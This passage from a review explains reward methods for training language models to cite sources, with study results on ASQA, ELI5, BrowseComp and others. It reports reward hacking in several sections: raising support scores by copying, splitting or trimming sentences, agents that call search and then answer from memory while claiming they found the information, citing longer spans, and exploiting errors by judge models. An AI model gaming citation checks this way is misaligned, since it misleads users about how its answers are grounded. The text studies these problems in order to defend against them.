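| QAMPARI (answers are lists) | Imitation only | 17.3% | 18.7% | 18.9% |
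| | Single score | 15.0% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
| | Separate rewards | 16.7% | 19.5% | 20.0% |

The separate rewards improved citations considerably on ELI5, somewhat on ASQA and hardly at all on QAMPARI. The single score helped less, although it included the same judgements about support. Like the single score, a human preference covers a whole answer, so it may be a weak way to teach support even when raters check every citation. But part of the difference between the two methods could come from the search, since only the model with separate rewards was trained on answers chosen sentence by sentence.

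The main weakness of these results is that the training rewards and the test scores came from the same automatic measures, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the entailment model scores highly. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions not used in training, the share of supported sentences rose from 51% to 66%, but a separate measure of how many claims were true stayed at about 84%.

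Huang and colleagues also trained the model with only some of the three rewards. With only the correctness reward, it wrote longer answers with more of the expected facts, but citation recall on ASQA was 50%, compared with 78% with all three rewards. Rewarding support alone can make answers less complete. With only the citation rewards, the model included 12.6% of the expected facts on QAMPARI, compared with 17.5% with all three.

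The trained model still misread its sources. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 of its answers and found that 63% of the citation errors were misinterpretations of the cited passages and 32% were irrelevant citations. They also noticed that answers stayed closer to the wording of the passages after training.

### Passing the check by copying, splitting or trimming

The earlier answer about the James Webb Space Telescope shows how a model could raise such a score without reading its sources any better. Only one of its three sentences had full support. If the reward is the share of sentences that their citations support, several edits would increase it:

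| Edit | Share supported |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Split the second sentence into its exoplanet claim and its Pillars of Creation claim | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Add "The James Webb Space Telescope is a telescope", with a citation | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Remove only the unsupported exoplanet claim | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Delete the first two sentences | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Replace the first two sentences with sentences copied from the pages cited for them | 3 of 3 (100%) |

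Removing the exoplanet claim is the honest way to fix the answer, but trimming and copying score higher. The trimmed answer mentions nothing the telescope has done so far. Copied sentences accurately report their source but may not address the question, as when Bing Chat copied text about biological evolution. Splitting the second sentence raises the score even though the unsupported claim remains.

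Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that trained models take some of these shortcuts. Their reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported by the retrieved passages. Support from any retrieved passage counted, so the reward did not test whether a citation pointed to the right one.

They express the reward in terms of copying:

R = *s*_written + *ρ*(*s*_copied − *s*_written)

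Here *ρ* is the share of sentences that the model copied, and the two *s* terms are the support rates for copied sentences and for those the model wrote itself. In one set of human-labeled answers, these rates were 98.1% and 87.8%, respectively. At those rates, a model that copies 40% of its sentences scores 91.9%. Copying 80% would raise the score to 96.0%, even if the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

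Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also tried two common defences, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a penalty for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers included |
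|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 | 6% | 46% |
| Support reward alone | 99% | 73% | 14 | 0% | 28% |
| With drift penalty | 92% | 39% | 60 | 15% | 42% |
| With copying penalty | 92% | 12% | 37 | 65% | 20% |

With the support reward alone, almost every sentence had support, but the answers shrank to 14 words and left out many of the expected facts. The drift penalty stopped the increase in copying, but the model more often refused to answer. The copying penalty harmed the answers most. The model refused most questions, and two thirds of its sentences contained so little information that the question alone supported them.

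Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards each sentence separately. A sentence gets no reward if the model copied at least half of it, if the checker would accept it given only the question, or if the passages don't support it. Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for that question, so copied or empty sentences no longer get credit for appearing in a good answer.

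The method was tested on four models and five sets of questions. In the median case, the share of the model's own sentences that were unsupported fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. A different model from the one used in training judged the errors. Human annotators checked one model on ELI5 and also found fewer unsupported sentences, 24.8% against 33.2%.

Coverage of a reference answer rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, whereas it fell to 42.0% with the ordinary support reward and drift penalty, and to 31.4% with the copying penalty. Two judge models rated the new answers about as useful as the original ones. Humans preferred the new answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and the rest were ties. This difference could be due to chance.

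Because the method rewards supported sentences but never refusals, the trained models refused less often than before, even when the passages did not contain the answer. Close paraphrases can still pass the copying test, although the trained models usually wrote fewer of them than the original models did.

### Rewarding citations that the statement depends on

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used no separate checker. Their method takes a statement the model has already written and measures how likely the same model would be to write it with different parts of the source document. If *C* is the whole document and *E* the cited sentences, the reward is the sum of two terms:

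Drop = log P(statement | *C*) − log P(statement | *C* without *E*)

Hold = log P(statement | *E*) − log P(statement | *C*)

The first term is high if removing the cited sentences makes the statement much less likely, and the second is high if the cited sentences are enough by themselves. When they are added, the probability given the whole document cancels out:

Reward = log P(statement | *E*) − log P(statement | *C* without *E*)

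Suppose, with invented figures, that the statement has a probability of 16% given only the cited sentences and 2% given everything else. The reward is ln(0.16 / 0.02), or 2.1. If the model had cited irrelevant sentences, the figures might be 1% and 20%, and the reward would be −3.0.

Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that could already cite individual sentences. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the system sampled ten sets of citations for each statement and kept the set with the highest reward. The second was to train the model with a variant of direct preference optimization, using pairs built from about 2,000 documents and questions. Each pair contained the same answer with its original citations and with the improved ones.

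On five sets of questions about long documents, average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with best-of-n, 77.9 with training and 79.1 with both. GPT-4o scored the citations but was not used to compute the reward, so this is stronger evidence of better support than a test that uses the same checker as training. Answer correctness hardly changed, from 69.6 before training to 69.8 after.

This result shows that preference training can improve citations when the preferences depend on the citations alone. In each of Chuang and colleagues' pairs, the two answers had identical statements, so length, confidence and style could not affect which one was preferred. When people compare whole answers, their preferences reflect all of these as well as the citations.

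Training directly on the improved citations also taught the model a shortcut. Because these citations were slightly longer than the originals, the model learned to cite more text. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, citation precision fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the improved ones. Precision then rose to 82.3%. Even with this correction, training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 nearly doubled the length of the citations and removed almost all of the gain.

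SelfCite improves the choice of source but not the statement. If nothing in the document supports a statement, best-of-n still picks whichever citation scores highest. The reward measures which sentences the model's output depends on, so it is closer to a test of faithful use than an entailment check is. But Chuang and colleagues tested whether the chosen sentences supported the statements, not whether faithful use improved.

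### Agents that search without using the results

Search agents run several searches before answering, and developers often train them with a reward for correct final answers. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of reward hacking that can result, in which an agent calls a search tool, ignores the results and answers from memory. If the answer is right, the agent still receives the full reward.

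One test replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained for correct answers and valid formatting, wrote that it had found the information. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

Proof-of-Use requires the agent to record after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, to cite them by number. The reward is the average of three parts:

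R = (*R*_citation + *R*_evidence + *R*_answer) / 3

The citation part of the reward checks only that the record is well formed and that the cited numbers exist. For the evidence part, the training software changes a result and measures how the agent's probability of calling it helpful changes. Suppose the agent had a 90% probability of calling a cited result helpful. If replacing the result's text with something off-topic lowers that to 30%, the reward is 0.6. If the probability stays at 90%, the reward is zero. When the agent has rejected the results, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards the agent if the probability rises.

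The answer part of the reward combines two scores, one for whether the cited evidence supports the answer and one for whether the answer is correct. Support counts for more at first, but the weight gradually shifts to correctness as the agent gets more answers right, so support counts least in the final stage of training.

Ma and colleagues compared their agent with a version of DeepResearcher that they had retrained with the same tools. A judge model marked more of the new agent's answers correct on all seven question sets, including 67% against 62% on HotpotQA. An agent trained to imitate good examples in the new format, without reinforcement learning, scored 46%.

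These results show more accurate answers, but Ma and colleagues did not report how often citations supported claims before and after training. The evidence reward also tests the agent's assessment of a search result rather than the answer it gives. An agent could learn to recognise corrupted results and still answer from memory when the results are good.

### Citation rewards for deep research

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, made the citation reward depend on a chain of facts. Their training questions describe an answer indirectly, through several people, places or works that the agent has to identify first. A language model breaks each question into factual statements. A statement counts only if the agent's final response names everything involved, the cited pages fully support the statement, and other supported statements connect it to the answer.

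The last condition stops an agent from earning points for true but unrelated facts. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by citing everything it found.

The total reward is

R = 0.7 × *correct* + 0.3 × *correct* × *chain*

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *chain* is the share of an answer's statements that passed, divided by the highest share in the group of sampled answers. A correct answer with the highest share gets a reward of 1, and a correct answer with half that share gets 0.85. A wrong answer gets 0 regardless of its citations.

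On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, the larger of the two agents answered 24.8% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 18.9% after training on correct answers alone. In both tests, the agents could read twice as much text as in training. At the training length, the gap was smaller, 17.9% against 16.0%. Checking citations therefore did not reduce the agents' accuracy and may have improved it. But these figures again measure only correct answers. The reward also accepts support from any cited page, so it does not teach the agent to put each citation beside the right claim.

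*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a reward closer to the reader's point of view. A judge model splits a research report into claims and gives each cited claim 1 point if its own sources fully support it, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It also decides whether each uncited claim needed a citation, and checks whether the cited extracts are relevant. The support and relevance scores are combined into an F1 for each claim, then averaged over the report. This penalises a true claim that cites the wrong page, but averaging over claims can still favour a report with fewer and safer claims.

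Any reward of this kind also depends on how accurate the judge is. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often models gain unearned points by taking the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and counting those that every judge on a separate panel rejected. Even with a strong training judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of these criteria for medical questions and 19% to 28% for science questions. The share did not grow during training. With a weaker judge, answer quality peaked partway through training and then declined. Many of these criteria may not concern citations, but a judge of support can also make errors that a model learns to exploit.

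### Preferences about where citations belong

People's preferences can also teach a model which sentences need a citation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) took 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged for problems such as vagueness, bias or missing medical sources. They showed people pairs of sentences and asked which one needed a citation more. After removing broken sentences, they had 2,596 pairs.

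People chose medical sentences most consistently, for example picking them over vague ones 76% of the time. Language models agreed with people on at most 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the models were more likely than people to cite sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed", and less likely to choose sentences containing numbers or personal names.

Ando and Harada then trained five models on about 1,200 of the pairs with direct preference optimization. Agreement rose by 9% to 12% of its starting value for three of them and fell slightly for the other two. The smallest model's agreement rose from about 50% to 56%. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear how much agreement a perfect model could reach.

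This training could help readers by teaching a model to put citations where they most want to check something. It can't teach the model to cite sources that support its claims, because the data contain no sources. A model could learn that every sentence with a number needs a citation, attach an irrelevant page to each one, and still be consistent with its training data.

### Citations attached after the fact

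Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because a page found afterwards can't have influenced the answer. The page may still support the answer. SelfCite's best-of-n also replaces citations after the model has written its answer, but it chooses among sentences that were already in the model's context and favours those that the cited statement depends on.

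Asking a model to cite while it writes does not guarantee that it uses its sources faithfully either. Wallat and colleagues tested such a model with an earlier form of the inserted-words test from the Heath Ledger example, and reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised.

Khan and Bhuyan later showed why such raw figures need a control. In one version of the test, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time. But the rate was 100% without the inserted words, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model was already citing for another sentence. Their own, much lower estimates come from a version in which the rate without the inserted words was zero.

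Khan and Bhuyan suggest turning the test into a reward, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the inserted words, but they have not trained a model this way. They also acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to use the passages. The penalty could then punish some reasonable citations.

*RSAT* (2026) trains small models to answer questions about tables and cite the relevant cells. Its results suggest that models need an explicit reward for staying faithful to the evidence they cite. Without that reward, one model's faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117 and another's from 0.972 to 0.031. The answers remained about as accurate and the citations still pointed to valid cells, so checking only the answers and citation format would have missed the drop. The size of the drop is less surprising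 if the score closely matches the reward that was removed. Tables are also an easier case than web pages because each cell has a fixed location and content.

### What companies disclose about their rewards

It is hard to tell how much commercial search assistants rely on rewards like these. The Google and OpenAI developer documentation described at the start covers how their systems attach and format citations, but not how the companies reward those systems in training. Microsoft's 2023 posts about collecting feedback on Bing don't cover this either. A thumbs-up for a whole answer would have the same limits as the votes on Search Arena.

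Chuang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Citations API, a commercial feature for citing supplied documents, and found that SelfCite's much smaller model came very close to it in citation quality. The comparison can't show whether the API's citation quality comes from training, from software that selects the passages, or both.
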